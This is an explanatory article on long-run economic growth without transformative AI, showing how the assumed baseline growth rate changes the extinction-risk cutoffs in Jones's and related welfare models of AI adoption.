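# Long-run economic growth without transformative AI: what models of AI and extinction risk assume

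## What does it mean to assume a growth rate without advanced AI?

Long-run economic growth is the increase in an economy's output per person over decades. Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether machines able to do research could speed up this growth enormously, and whether the same machines might kill everyone. In a handful of papers, they weigh the two possibilities by asking how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for much faster growth.

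Transformative AI means AI that can do most economically valuable work, including research, and so raise growth far above its past rate. It has less to add if incomes would quadruple by the end of the century without it than if they would stall. Anyone who models AI and extinction risk therefore has to specify a path of income per person for a world that does not use transformative AI. This path, the no-AI baseline, often takes up a single line in a list of parameters.

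### Income per person, and whose income

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. Real output per person is GDP adjusted for inflation and divided by the population. Economists also call it income per person, because what buyers pay for output becomes someone's wages, profits, rent or taxes. Consumption is the part of income that people enjoy now instead of investing. In long-run models, consumption and income usually grow at the same rate, so one growth rate describes both.

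News reports mostly quote growth in total output, which is faster than growth in output per person when the population is rising. *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* (Guillemette, 2025) projects that growth in total world output will slow from about 2.9 percent a year now to about 1.3 percent late in the century. Growth in output per person slows much less, from about 2 percent to 1.25 percent, because most of the slowdown in total output comes from a working-age population that grows more slowly and then shrinks.

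A modeller also has to decide whose income the baseline describes. Frontier growth is the growth of income per person in the most productive economies, usually represented by the United States. Poorer countries can add catch-up growth by adopting methods used at the frontier. In Guillemette's baseline scenario, income per person grows 2.6 percent a year in the large emerging economies between 2025 and 2050, compared with 1.5 percent in the OECD countries. Average world income can therefore grow faster than frontier income for a long time, but not forever, because the extra growth shrinks as the gap closes.

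Underneath all of these figures lies labour efficiency, which is how much a worker produces with given equipment. Chalaux and Guillemette (2019), in *The OECD potential output estimation methodology*, write output as

Y = (E × L)^0.67 × K^0.33

where Y is real GDP, L is employment, K is the stock of productive buildings and machines, and E is labour efficiency. The 0.67 is the share of national income that goes to labour. Data exist for Y and L, and the OECD can estimate K from investment records. Nobody measures E. The OECD solves the equation for it, so E is whatever remains after counting workers and equipment: better technology, but also schooling, management and plain measurement error.

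Long-run growth depends on E, even though E is a leftover. If E stopped rising, firms could still buy more machines, but in this equation doubling the equipment per worker raises output per worker by only about 26 percent, and as the stock grows, more of each year's investment goes on replacing what wears out. Employing a larger share of people would also help, but only until everyone who could work did. If E rises 1 percent a year and equipment keeps pace with output, output per worker rises 1 percent a year with no built-in limit. Many economists instead report total factor productivity, which credits the improvement to labour and capital together. In this equation, a 1 percent rise in labour efficiency is equivalent to a 0.67 percent rise in total factor productivity, a difference that matters when comparing forecasts.

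### What a percentage point does in 75 years

Growth compounds, with each year's increase building on all the earlier ones. The number of years an economy needs to double is roughly 70 divided by its percentage growth rate. Over the 75 years from 2025 to 2100, small differences in the rate lead to large differences in income.

| Growth of income per person | Years to double | Income after 75 years (today = 1) |
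|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 70 | 2.1 |
| 1.25 percent | 56 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 percent | 47 | 3.1 |
| 2 percent | 35 | 4.4 |
| 10 percent | 7 | about 1,270 |

Over 75 years, growth of 1 percent a year would make the world about twice as rich, while 2 percent would make it more than four times as rich. Mistaking growth in total output for growth in output per person can cause a similarly large error, since 2.9 percent a year would multiply income 8.5 times over the same period.

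US GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones notes in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). That is roughly 1.9 percent a year. At 1 percent, the rise would have been less than fivefold. The 10 percent row shows the sort of growth rate Jones uses for a world with transformative AI. It gives a more than 50-fold rise in 40 years, whereas US income per person only doubled over the past 40, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of Jones's work from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

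### A lower level is not a lower rate

Some shocks make an economy poorer than it would have been without changing its later growth rate, while others lower the growth rate itself. The data may look the same in both cases for a year or two.

If a disaster permanently cuts an economy's income by 5 percent, but growth then returns to its earlier rate of 2 percent a year, the economy reaches each later level of income about two and a half years late. In 2100 its income is still 5 percent below the old path. If there is no disaster but growth slips from 2 to 1.5 percent a year, the loss is smaller at first and takes about ten years to reach 5 percent. By 2100 income is 31 percent below the old path, and the gap is still widening.

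Growth theorists disagree about which events change the long-run growth rate and which change only the level of income. In one large family of models, as Jones (2022) points out in *The End of Economic Growth?*, standard policies have "level effects instead of growth effects", meaning that a good policy makes people permanently richer without permanently raising the growth rate. In these models, bad events likewise lower income without permanently slowing growth. A forecaster who mistakes a temporary shock for a change in the growth rate will build it into the forecast for every year to 2100.

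### The planner

Papers that weigh growth against extinction usually use a social planner, a hypothetical decision-maker who adds up everyone's welfare, now and in the future, under one set of rules. In Jones's 2023 model, the planner compares total welfare with and without AI. Without AI, consumption per person grows 2 percent a year. With AI, it grows 10 percent a year, or in an extreme case becomes infinite immediately, but there is some chance that every human dies at the moment of adoption. The risk cutoff is the highest one-time probability of extinction at which the planner would still choose AI.

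If a planner rejects advanced AI, income still grows at the baseline rate. A higher baseline rate therefore strengthens the case for rejecting AI.

How much easier depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar of consumption falls as people get richer. Economists call the speed of that decline the curvature of utility and write it as γ. At γ = 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. At γ = 2, it cuts that value to a quarter, and at γ = 3, to an eighth.

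When γ is above 1, welfare also has an upper limit, however much consumption grows. Jones starts from the estimate that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. With γ = 2, this puts the welfare of a year at today's consumption at 6 and the limit at 7. Doubling consumption raises welfare to 6.5, which closes half the remaining gap. Without transformative AI, consumption would double in 35 years at a steady 2 percent growth rate, or in 70 years at 1 percent.

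The planner gives less weight to those later years. The effective discount rate, R, is the yearly rate at which future welfare loses weight after allowing for births and deaths. Impatience and deaths raise it, and births lower it because they add people whose lives count. In Jones's main case, impatience minus the birth rate is 1 percent and the death rate is 1 percent, so R is 2 percent, which matches the growth rate only by coincidence. At that rate, a year of welfare 35 years from now counts about half as much as one today, and a year in 2100 counts less than a quarter as much. Two baselines that differ only after 2080 will therefore look nearly alike to this planner, though they would not if R were close to zero.

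Jones's planner chooses between AI now and AI never. Real proposals are more often about delay, and Jones grants that waiting may be best if the risk can fall in the meantime. The assumed growth rate without AI matters much less when evaluating a delay. Over a ten-year pause, income rises 22 percent at 2 percent growth and 10 percent at 1 percent, a modest difference compared with the gap over a century.

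### Three paths

Three baselines cover most of the ground between optimism and stagnation.

On the **steady path**, income per person grows 2 percent a year without end, reaching 4.4 times today's level in 2100. This path extends the American record. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a 2026 essay by Jones, describes American growth as stable at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years.

On the **slowdown path**, growth of income per person falls from 2 percent to 1.25 percent by 2050 and stays there. These figures come from Guillemette's baseline scenario for the OECD. If growth falls evenly until 2050, income per person in 2100 is about 2.8 times today's. The path is a world average that includes catch-up by poorer countries and moderate climate damage, so it is not directly comparable to a figure taken from American history.

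On the **levelling-off path**, growth starts at 2 percent and fades to zero as the population shrinks, and income rises toward a ceiling. The idea comes from Jones's 2022 paper. People discover the ideas that raise productivity, so a shrinking population discovers fewer of them, and progress dwindles if each new idea is also harder to find than the last.

The ceiling on income per person is far from settled. In an example from Jones, growth starts at 1 percent and the population falls 1 percent a year. Income per person ends up 60 to 90 percent above today's if ideas are getting harder to find, and about 2.7 times today's if they are not. If growth starts at 2 percent, as it does in the levelling-off path, the same equations put the ceiling at 1.9 to 2.4 times today's income if ideas are getting harder to find, and 7.4 times if they are not. The steady path doesn't reach 7.4 times today's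 income this century, so people could still be fairly rich in a world where growth stops.

### A future that nobody will observe

The no-AI baseline is a counterfactual. Once AI is in wide use, nobody can observe the income that people would have had without it. Even a country that banned AI would be a poor control group, since it could still import medicines and machines designed with AI's help.

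Economists already face a small version of this problem when they estimate how much the boom in data centres has changed the US economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) simulated the economy without the boom using FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model. Spending on data centres and their equipment had climbed 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of that. In the simulation, the buildout left GDP only 0.3 percent higher than it would have been, or 0.6 percent with the accompanying stock market boom. This is a level effect, so if spending holds at its projected end-of-2026 share of GDP, the gain from the buildout flattens out at about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028. Other accounts of the boom suggest a much larger effect. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton 2026) found a significant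 contribution to growth in the first nine months of 2025, and a 2026 PYMNTS headline reads *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth*. Furman's estimate has the advantage of an explicit comparison with an economy without the boom, though Furman warns that it comes from a single model. It also leaves out any effect of AI on productivity, which is the part that matters over decades.

AI's effect on productivity is even harder to isolate. US labour productivity grew about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4 percent a year since 2022, but *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the data are too limited to show whether AI caused the increase. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a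 small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and think the increase mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

Forecasts that modellers might use as a baseline are starting to include the effects of AI. In its 2026 outlook, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) lists wider use of generative AI among the factors behind its growth projection. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts the boost at only 0.1 percentage point over 2026 to 2036, but CBO's projection is no longer a forecast without AI.

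Whether that is a fault depends on which kinds of AI the baseline is meant to exclude. It excludes transformative AI, but ordinary AI may well belong in it. In an interview with Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, Furman expected US productivity growth to settle at around 2.5 percent a year, up from 1.5, rather than the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley imagine. AI of that kind resembles electricity, semiconductors and the internet, a comparison Jones accepts as a minimum case in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. All three technologies arrived during the 150 years of 2 percent growth, and growth might well have slowed without them. If ordinary AI is the next such technology, excluding all AI from the baseline could be enough to put it below 2 percent.

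## How does the assumed rate set the cost of caution?

Jones built two models of the planner's choice in the 2023 working paper, which later became a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

In the first model, consumption grows only while a planner runs an AI, then stays constant forever. The AI raises consumption 10 percent a year and carries, say, a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, and the planner decides how many years to run it. With log utility (γ = 1), the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. Because the model has no growth without AI, it cannot show how faster or slower ordinary growth would change the planner's choice. In the second model, the economy keeps growing without AI, and the arithmetic can be done by hand.

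### From one year's welfare to a risk cutoff

Set consumption per person today to 1. For γ above 1, Jones writes the welfare of one person in one year as

u(c) = ū − 1 / [(γ−1) × c^(γ−1)]

where c is consumption and ū is a constant. At γ = 2 this is just ū − 1/c. Jones gives death a welfare of zero, so without ū every life would score below zero and the planner would prefer extinction to any level of wealth. The constant lifts ordinary life above death. It is also the ceiling on welfare, because the subtracted term shrinks toward zero as consumption grows.

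Nobody can observe ū directly, but people reveal something about it when they pay to reduce their risk of dying. To express a year of life in units of consumption, Jones divides its welfare by the value of one extra unit of consumption. At today's consumption that extra unit is worth exactly 1. That is why valuing a year of life at six years' consumption puts today's welfare at 6. It follows that

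ū = 6 + 1/(γ−1)

which is 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3.

The figure of six comes from valuing the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, and consumption at about $40,000 a year. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) keeps the $10 million but uses a more recent consumption figure of $56,000, which would make a year of life worth only about four and a half years' consumption. But official values of life have risen too. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates every year, gives a value of $13.2 million for 2023. Spread over 40 years and divided by $56,000, that comes to 5.9, so six still looks reasonable.

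The next step is to add up the years. If consumption grows at rate g, it reaches e^(gt) after t years, and the planner gives that year's welfare a weight of e^(−Rt). The ceiling part of welfare is the same every year. A constant stream discounted at rate R adds up to the yearly amount divided by R, so this part comes to ū/R. The shortfall below the ceiling shrinks by (γ−1)g a year as people get richer, and it also loses weight at rate R. Its total is therefore smaller when growth is faster. Subtracting it gives

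U(g) = ū/R − 1 / [(γ−1) × (R + (γ−1)g)]

The size of the starting population multiplies welfare equally with and without AI, so it drops out.

With γ = 2, R = 2 percent and baseline growth of 2 percent, welfare without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 350 − 25 = 325. With AI growth of 10 percent it is 350 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7. If AI kills everyone with probability δ, the planner expects (1 − δ) × 341.7 from adopting it, and the two choices are equally good when

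δ = 1 − U(no-AI growth) / U(AI growth)

The risk cutoff is one minus the ratio of the two welfare totals, which here is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. At γ = 3 the totals are 316.7 and 322.7, so the cutoff is 1.9 percent. Both cutoffs match those Jones published.

The cutoff is also the share of the AI world's welfare that the planner gives up by refusing, so it directly measures the cost of caution. It may overstate the risk that people would accept, because this planner considers a 10 percent chance of extinction exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and a planner who agreed with them would have lower cutoffs.

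### Changing only the baseline

Jones keeps baseline growth at 2 percent throughout. Nothing else in the formula has to move when that number does. At γ = 2, welfare with AI stays at 341.7, while welfare without it is

- 350 − 1/0.02 = 300 at zero growth,
- 350 − 1/0.03 = 316.7 at 1 percent,
- 350 − 1/0.05 = 330 at 3 percent.

Log utility needs a slightly different formula because it has no ceiling. A year's welfare is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, and the total is 6/R + g/R². At R = 2 percent, the total is 300 + 2,500g, which is 550 with AI and, at 2 percent baseline growth, 350 without it.

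| Baseline growth | Cutoff, log utility | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 45.5 percent | 12.2 percent | 7.0 percent |
| 1 percent | 40.9 percent | 7.3 percent | 3.2 percent |
| 1.5 percent | 38.6 percent | 5.9 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 2 percent | 36.4 percent | 4.9 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 3 percent | 31.8 percent | 3.4 percent | 1.2 percent |

Only the γ = 2 and γ = 3 entries in the 2 percent row are Jones's own. Jones reports 35 percent for log utility, using γ = 1.01 as an approximation. The other entries come from the same formulas with a different baseline.

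At γ = 2, lowering the baseline from 2 percent to 1 percent raises the cutoff by half, which is enough to reverse a decision at risk levels that experts take seriously. Jones's 2025 paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. A planner with γ = 2 who believed the 5 percent figure would narrowly refuse AI if incomes would grow 2 percent a year without it, but would accept it at 1.5 percent. One who believed the 10 percent figure would refuse at every growth rate in the table except zero.

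Changing the assumed value of a year of life moves all these cutoffs in the same proportion. At γ = 2, valuing a year of life at four and a half years' consumption instead of six raises the cutoff from 4.9 to about 6.3 percent with 2 percent growth, and from 7.3 to 9.4 percent with 1 percent growth, so the cutoff with slower growth is still one and a half times the other.

### Why a ceiling on welfare makes the baseline matter more

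With log utility, each percentage point of growth adds 25 units to total welfare, whether growth rises from 0 to 1 percent or from 9 to 10. The gain from AI therefore depends only on the gap between growth with AI and growth without it. Lowering the baseline from 2 to 1 percent widens that gap from 8 points to 9, an increase of one-eighth, and raises the cutoff by the same proportion.

With γ = 2, the first percentage points of growth add much more welfare than later ones. Raising growth from 0 to 2 percent adds 25 units of welfare, while raising it from 2 to 10 percent adds only 16.7, because much of the shortfall below the ceiling has already gone. If baseline growth is 1 percent instead of 2, AI adds 25 units instead of 16.7, although the gap between the growth rates widens only from 8 points to 9. At γ = 3 the early points matter even more, and the same change in the baseline raises the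 cutoff by more than two-thirds.

The log cutoff moves further in percentage points, by 4.5 compared with 2.4 at γ = 2. But someone who would accept a 36 percent chance of extinction will seldom change their mind on learning that the cutoff is really 41 percent. A shift in the cutoff between 3 and 12 percent could change many people's minds.

The choice of γ still matters more than the choice of baseline. At a 2 percent baseline, switching from γ = 2 to log utility multiplies the cutoff by more than seven, while moving across the whole range of baselines in the table changes it by a factor of less than four. Economists also disagree about γ. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the UK Treasury, puts the plausible range for Britain at 1 to 1.5 and recommends 1.25. With γ = 1.25, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 17.3 percent at 2 percent growth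 and 19.3 percent at 1.5 percent growth.

Estimates of γ made for appraising projects such as roads and hospitals rest on evidence that includes saving, tax schedules and expert opinion, and none of it concerns extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that the standard utility function makes one parameter govern both the trade-off between present and future consumption and humanity's willingness to risk its own existence. A low γ might be right for the trade-off over time but badly wrong for extinction risk. Comparisons of baselines should hold γ fixed, since a small change in it could outweigh the effect of the growth rate.

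### If AI delivered unlimited consumption at once

In Jones's extreme case of infinite consumption, called a singularity, the welfare total for γ above 1 is simply ū/R, and the cutoff reduces to

δ = 1/[1 + (γ−1)v] × R/[R + (γ−1)g₀]

where v is the value of a year of life, here 6, and g₀ is baseline growth.

The first fraction is the share of the welfare ceiling that people lack today. At γ = 2 they have 6 out of a possible 7, so the fraction is one-seventh. At γ = 3 it is one-thirteenth. The second fraction is the share of that missing welfare that ordinary growth would not supply, with later years discounted. When γ = 2 and baseline growth and R are both 2 percent, it is one-half, so ordinary growth would deliver half of what an infinitely productive AI could offer. Multiplying the two fractions gives a cutoff of one-fourteenth, or 7.1 percent. At γ = 3 the cutoff is one-thirty-ninth, or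 2.6 percent.

With no baseline growth, the second fraction is 1 and the cutoff at γ = 2 is 14.3 percent, which is the most risk this planner would ever accept for the sake of consumption alone. The cutoff falls to 9.5 percent at 1 percent growth and to 5.7 percent at 3 percent growth.

Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10 percent a year "would be just as good as a singularity". This roughly holds in the model for γ = 2, where going from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent. Lowering baseline growth from 2 to 1 percent, while leaving AI growth at 10 percent, raises the cutoff from 4.9 to 7.3 percent. So whether incomes would grow 1 or 2 percent a year without AI matters about as much to this planner as whether AI will bring very fast growth or limitless wealth, though modellers tend to spend far more effort on the second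 question.

If γ is 1 or less, a singularity yields infinite welfare. The planner would then take any gamble short of certain extinction, whatever the baseline growth rate. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer values of γ above 1.

#### A more patient planner

The singularity formula depends on baseline growth and R only through their ratio. A planner who gives more weight to the future is therefore more sensitive to the baseline. When Jones lowers R from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, the singularity cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. Halving baseline growth to 1 percent then raises the cutoff to 5.1 percent, an increase of nearly two-thirds, compared with an increase of a third when R is 2 percent.

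As R approaches zero, so does Jones's cutoff, and no risk of extinction is worth taking even for infinite consumption. Jones attributes this to the endless future at stake and to the finite welfare that even a singularity delivers in any given year. The result also depends on positive baseline growth. If incomes keep rising, people spend almost all of an endless future close to the welfare ceiling with or without AI, so AI can add very little relative to what it puts at risk. If incomes never rise, people remain one-seventh below the ceiling forever, and the cutoff stays at 14.3 percent however patient the planner is. For a planner who hardly discounts the future, the cutoff therefore depends more on whether growth continues at all than on whether it runs at 1 or 2 percent.

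#### Longer lives

All the cutoffs so far assume that AI makes people richer without helping them live longer. Jones also tries an AI that halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5. With AI growth of 10 percent and γ = 2, the cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 percent, because the limit on how much people can benefit from consumption does not apply to extra years of life. The baseline growth rate then has a much smaller proportional effect on the cutoff. Lowering baseline growth from 2 percent to zero raises the cutoff from 29 to 34.5 percent, and raising it to 3 percent lowers the cutoff to 27.9.

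That comparison also depends on the death rate assumed without AI. Jones holds it at 1 percent forever, as though medicine would otherwise stop improving. If ordinary research also lengthened lives, AI would have less to add and the cutoff would fall. A planner who expects AI to cure diseases should probably worry more about this assumption than about the growth rate of income.

### Discounting goods and discounting welfare

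Growth also appears in the formula that economists use to compare future goods with present ones. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate by a philosopher, derives it from a welfare total much like Jones's:

discount rate on goods = impatience + γ × growth

Suppose someone can give up a little consumption now to provide a little more in 35 years. Under the Ramsey rule, impatience lowers the value of the later benefit. So does growth, because the people who receive it will be richer and an extra dollar will do less for them.

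Governments use the rule to appraise public projects. According to Freeman and Groom, the UK Treasury's appraisal guide, the Green Book, currently sets a rate of 3.5 percent, the sum of three parts: 0.5 percent for impatience, 2 percent for growth multiplied by a γ of 1, and 1 percent for risk. They recommend lowering the growth figure to 1.5 percent. On its own, that change would cut the rate to 3 percent and raise the present value of £100 in 30 years' time from about £36 to about £41.

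A lower baseline therefore makes future goods more valuable today. The table of cutoffs already includes this effect, so adding it because the lives at stake are also in the future would count it twice. The declining value of extra consumption is built into u(c), and the planner's R discounts welfare, which needs no further adjustment for wealth.

R accounts for births and deaths, so the discount rate on an extra unit of consumption for every person alive is R + γg. For example, if R is 2 percent, γ is 2 and consumption grows 2 percent a year, that rate is 6 percent a year. Consumption doubles after about 35 years, when a year of life has a welfare value of 6.5. Discounted at R, that is worth 3.25 today.

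The calculation can also be done in units of goods. Once consumption has doubled, an extra unit of it is worth only a quarter as much as today, so it takes 26 units to match the welfare of that year of life, compared with 6 today. Discounting 26 units at 6 percent for 35 years divides them by eight, which again gives 3.25. The results match because people's growing willingness to pay for life exactly offsets the higher discount rate.

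It would be a mistake to combine the two methods and discount the 6.5 units of welfare at 6 percent, which would make the year of life worth only 0.8. Using the goods rate in place of R throughout Jones's formula would raise the cutoff from 4.9 to 5.7 percent at 2 percent growth, and from 3.4 to 4.3 percent at 3 percent growth. At zero growth the cutoff would stay at 12.2 percent, because the two rates are then equal. Double counting therefore makes the planner too tolerant of risk and understates the difference between baselines.

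Britain's Green Book applies the same logic to health. It discounts years of healthy life at 1.5 percent, leaving out the growth term because an extra year of health does not lose value when people get richer. In the technical annexes to their review, Freeman and Groom show that officials could instead raise the money value of a healthy year by 2 percent annually and discount it at 3.5 percent. Either way, a healthy year 30 years from now is worth about 64 or 65 percent as much as one today. If officials used the higher rate without raising the money value, it would be worth 36 percent as much.

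The Ramsey rule also applies only to small changes to an existing consumption path. As Greaves explains, multiplying a large difference in consumption by the value of one extra unit gives the wrong answer, because that value changes as consumption changes. AI growth of 10 percent would make a very large difference. With γ = 2 and R = 2 percent, the discount rate on goods would be 6 percent in the world without AI and 22 percent in the world with it, and neither rate can be used to compare the two worlds. The solution is to calculate total welfare on each path, as Jones does. Freeman and Groom similarly recommend an explicit welfare analysis instead of a standard discount rate for public projects so large that they might change the economy's growth rate.

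The goods rate is still useful for smaller decisions, such as whether to spend a bit more this year on research that would pay off in 2060. A modeller who uses it alongside a risk cutoff should base both on the same growth assumption. Taking the rate from bond yields would not guarantee that. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that asset prices should respond to the prospect of transformative AI, whether investors expect it to speed up growth or to kill everyone. People who expect to be much richer, for instance, are less willing to save, which pushes interest rates up. Today's bond yields may therefore reflect some chance of transformative AI, which the no-AI baseline is meant to exclude.

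## What growth rates do published models of AI risk assume?

Researchers who weigh AI-driven growth against the risk of extinction mostly assume a single baseline growth rate without transformative AI, at or just under 2 percent a year, and focus on other parameters. Some set no baseline.

### Jones's two baselines, and Houlden's correction

Jones's paper uses two baseline growth rates. In the simple model, growth is zero once the AI is off, and in the richer model it is 2 percent a year. Jones gives no separate argument for the 2 percent, though it matches the historical US growth rate, and holds it fixed in all the paper's calculations.

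The simple model assumes zero growth without AI, which favors using AI because a planner who turns it off gives up all further growth. In *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post for effective altruists, Tom Houlden (2024) instead let income grow 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. He also spread the extinction risk over the years in which the AI runs. The effect was largest with nearly logarithmic utility (γ = 1.01), 10 percent growth with AI, a 1 percent extinction risk for each year of use and a 5 percent discount rate. In that case, the best period of AI use fell from 37 years to 15, and the total chance of extinction that the planner accepts fell from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

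With exact log utility, the result is easy to work out by hand. In Jones's simple model, the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption, equals AI growth divided by the yearly extinction risk, which here is 10. A year of life starts out worth six years' consumption, and each decade of 10 percent growth adds one more, so getting from six to ten takes 40 years. With ordinary growth in the model, the stopping point becomes

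(AI growth − baseline growth) / yearly risk − baseline growth / discount rate

which is 8/1 − 2/5, or 7.6, and the planner gets there in 16 years. The first term has shrunk because AI now adds only 8 points of growth. The second term appears because extinction would also destroy the growth that people would have had without AI.

A more patient planner cares more about that lost growth. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the planner runs the AI for only 10 years. At 1 percent, the planner would stop when the value of life reaches 6, which is already its value at the start, so there is no reason to run the AI. Houlden likewise found that ordinary growth of 2 percent can rule out AI when the discount rate is low. In the version without ordinary growth, the discount rate makes no difference.

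Houlden describes the effect as more modest in the other cases, which is true when it is measured in years. With log utility and AI growth of 30 percent, for instance, the period of use falls only from 80 years to 72. But ordinary growth can also determine whether the planner uses AI at all. At γ = 2, with AI growth back at 10 percent and a 5 percent discount rate, the period is four and a half years with no ordinary growth, under two years with 1 percent growth, and zero with 2 percent.

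Houlden kept the 2 percent baseline when valuing a six-month pause before the launch of an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk. A pause that cut the yearly risk by a tenth or a twentieth raised welfare by up to 3.27 percent when γ was low. In some other cases, it lowered welfare by about 0.4 percent. Because the pause is short, a different baseline would hardly change these figures. Houlden also estimated the best length for a pause, but announced in 2025 that a coding error had affected those estimates.

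### Growiec and Prettner: 1.75 percent

In the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner assume growth of 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover. They base this on "historical data", without naming a country or period. In a footnote, they cite the OECD's projection of slower growth and acknowledge that the true rate may be lower because of ageing populations, diminishing returns to research and the cost of cutting carbon emissions, though narrow AI might offset some of this. They vary the discount rate from 0.2 to 5 percent, γ from 0.7 to 2 and AI growth from 5 to 40 percent, but keep baseline growth at 1.75 percent throughout.

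The paper also uses the same 1.75 percent growth rate for a world where nobody builds transformative AI and a world where people build it but keep control of the important decisions. Elsewhere, the paper forecasts faster growth in the second world, so 1.75 percent is probably too low for it.

In an example that Growiec and Prettner consider reasonable, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and growth with AI is 30 percent. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28 percent. Their text gives the figure as 0.0028 percent, but their table has 0.0028 as a proportion, and their formula agrees with the table. The maximum accepted risk would rise to 0.32 percent if baseline growth were lowered to 1 percent, and to 0.38 percent if it were lowered to zero.

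Unlike Jones, they also ask how late extinction would have to come for the planner to accept it if AI were certain to kill everyone eventually. In the same example, the answer is 196 years after the takeover, or 42 years with log utility. A baseline of 1 percent would shorten the 196 years only to about 192.

#### Where the baseline changes the kind of answer

The baseline growth rate matters far more in the model when γ is below 1 and the planner is very patient. With γ below 1, each year's welfare has no ceiling, and as people get richer it ends up growing at about (1−γ) times the growth rate of consumption. Total welfare is finite only if the discount rate exceeds this rate.

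At γ = 0.7 and 1.75 percent growth, yearly welfare eventually grows about 0.53 percent a year. This is faster than the 0.2 percent discount rate, so total welfare is infinite without AI. It is also infinite with AI as long as there is some chance of survival, so Growiec and Prettner mark the tolerated risk of immediate extinction as "not defined". If baseline growth were below about 0.67 percent (0.2 divided by 0.3), total welfare would be finite without AI but still infinite with it, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

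The answer to the second question also reverses. With baseline growth of 1.75 percent, this planner rejects any AI that is certain to kill everyone, however late, because the future without AI has infinite value and a future that ends in extinction has only finite value. With baseline growth of 0.5 percent, the same planner would accept an AI that brought 30 percent growth and killed everyone after 59 years.

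The steady path and the slowdown path both stay above 0.67 percent forever. The levelling-off path eventually drops below that rate, which would reverse this planner's answer. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of γ above 1, which avoid this problem because welfare is then always finite.

### Models with no fixed baseline

In the 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. The model doesn't include a world without AI, so it has no baseline growth rate. It takes the path of income as given, and Jones suggests thinking of income as growing rapidly because of AI. In the main case, the extinction risk is 1 percent over ten years, enough spending could remove half of it, and optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year.

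Growth can affect the optimal level of spending in Jones's model by changing the value of the years that people stand to lose. Jones fixes the value of a life at $10 million and leaves out any benefit from AI. Modelling growth explicitly would probably not change the result much. With γ = 2 and a year of life worth six years' consumption, 40 years of life are worth only about 5 percent more if consumption grows 2 percent a year than if it never grows. By comparison, halving the value of life in Jones's model lowers optimal spending to 8.3 percent of GDP.

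Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question the assumption in the other models that the world without AI is safe. They assume that technology grows at a constant positive rate and ask how that rate affects humanity's chance of survival. Existing technologies such as nuclear weapons may already carry some risk of extinction each year, and if technology stopped improving, that risk would never fall. If the risk were 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000.

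Faster growth shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1 percent until technology doubles. At 2 percent growth, doubling takes 35 years and the total risk is 3.4 percent, while at 1 percent growth it takes 70 years and the total risk is 6.8 percent. Growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer, the yearly risk can rise for a while and then decline toward zero. In a 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

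If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right, slow growth without AI would reduce the planner's safety as well as income, and the risk cutoff would rise for both reasons. But they attach conditions that make their argument weaker for AI than for growth in general. The argument applies when all technologies speed up together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology speeds up but safety measures arrive no sooner, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. The danger may also come from introducing a technology, as in Jones's richer model. In that case, introducing it sooner doesn't change the danger, and never introducing it avoids the danger.

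### A baseline that already contains automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, simulate American growth without extinction risk. They treat AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over tasks from people. In their main simulation, machines keep improving relative to workers as fast as they have in American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

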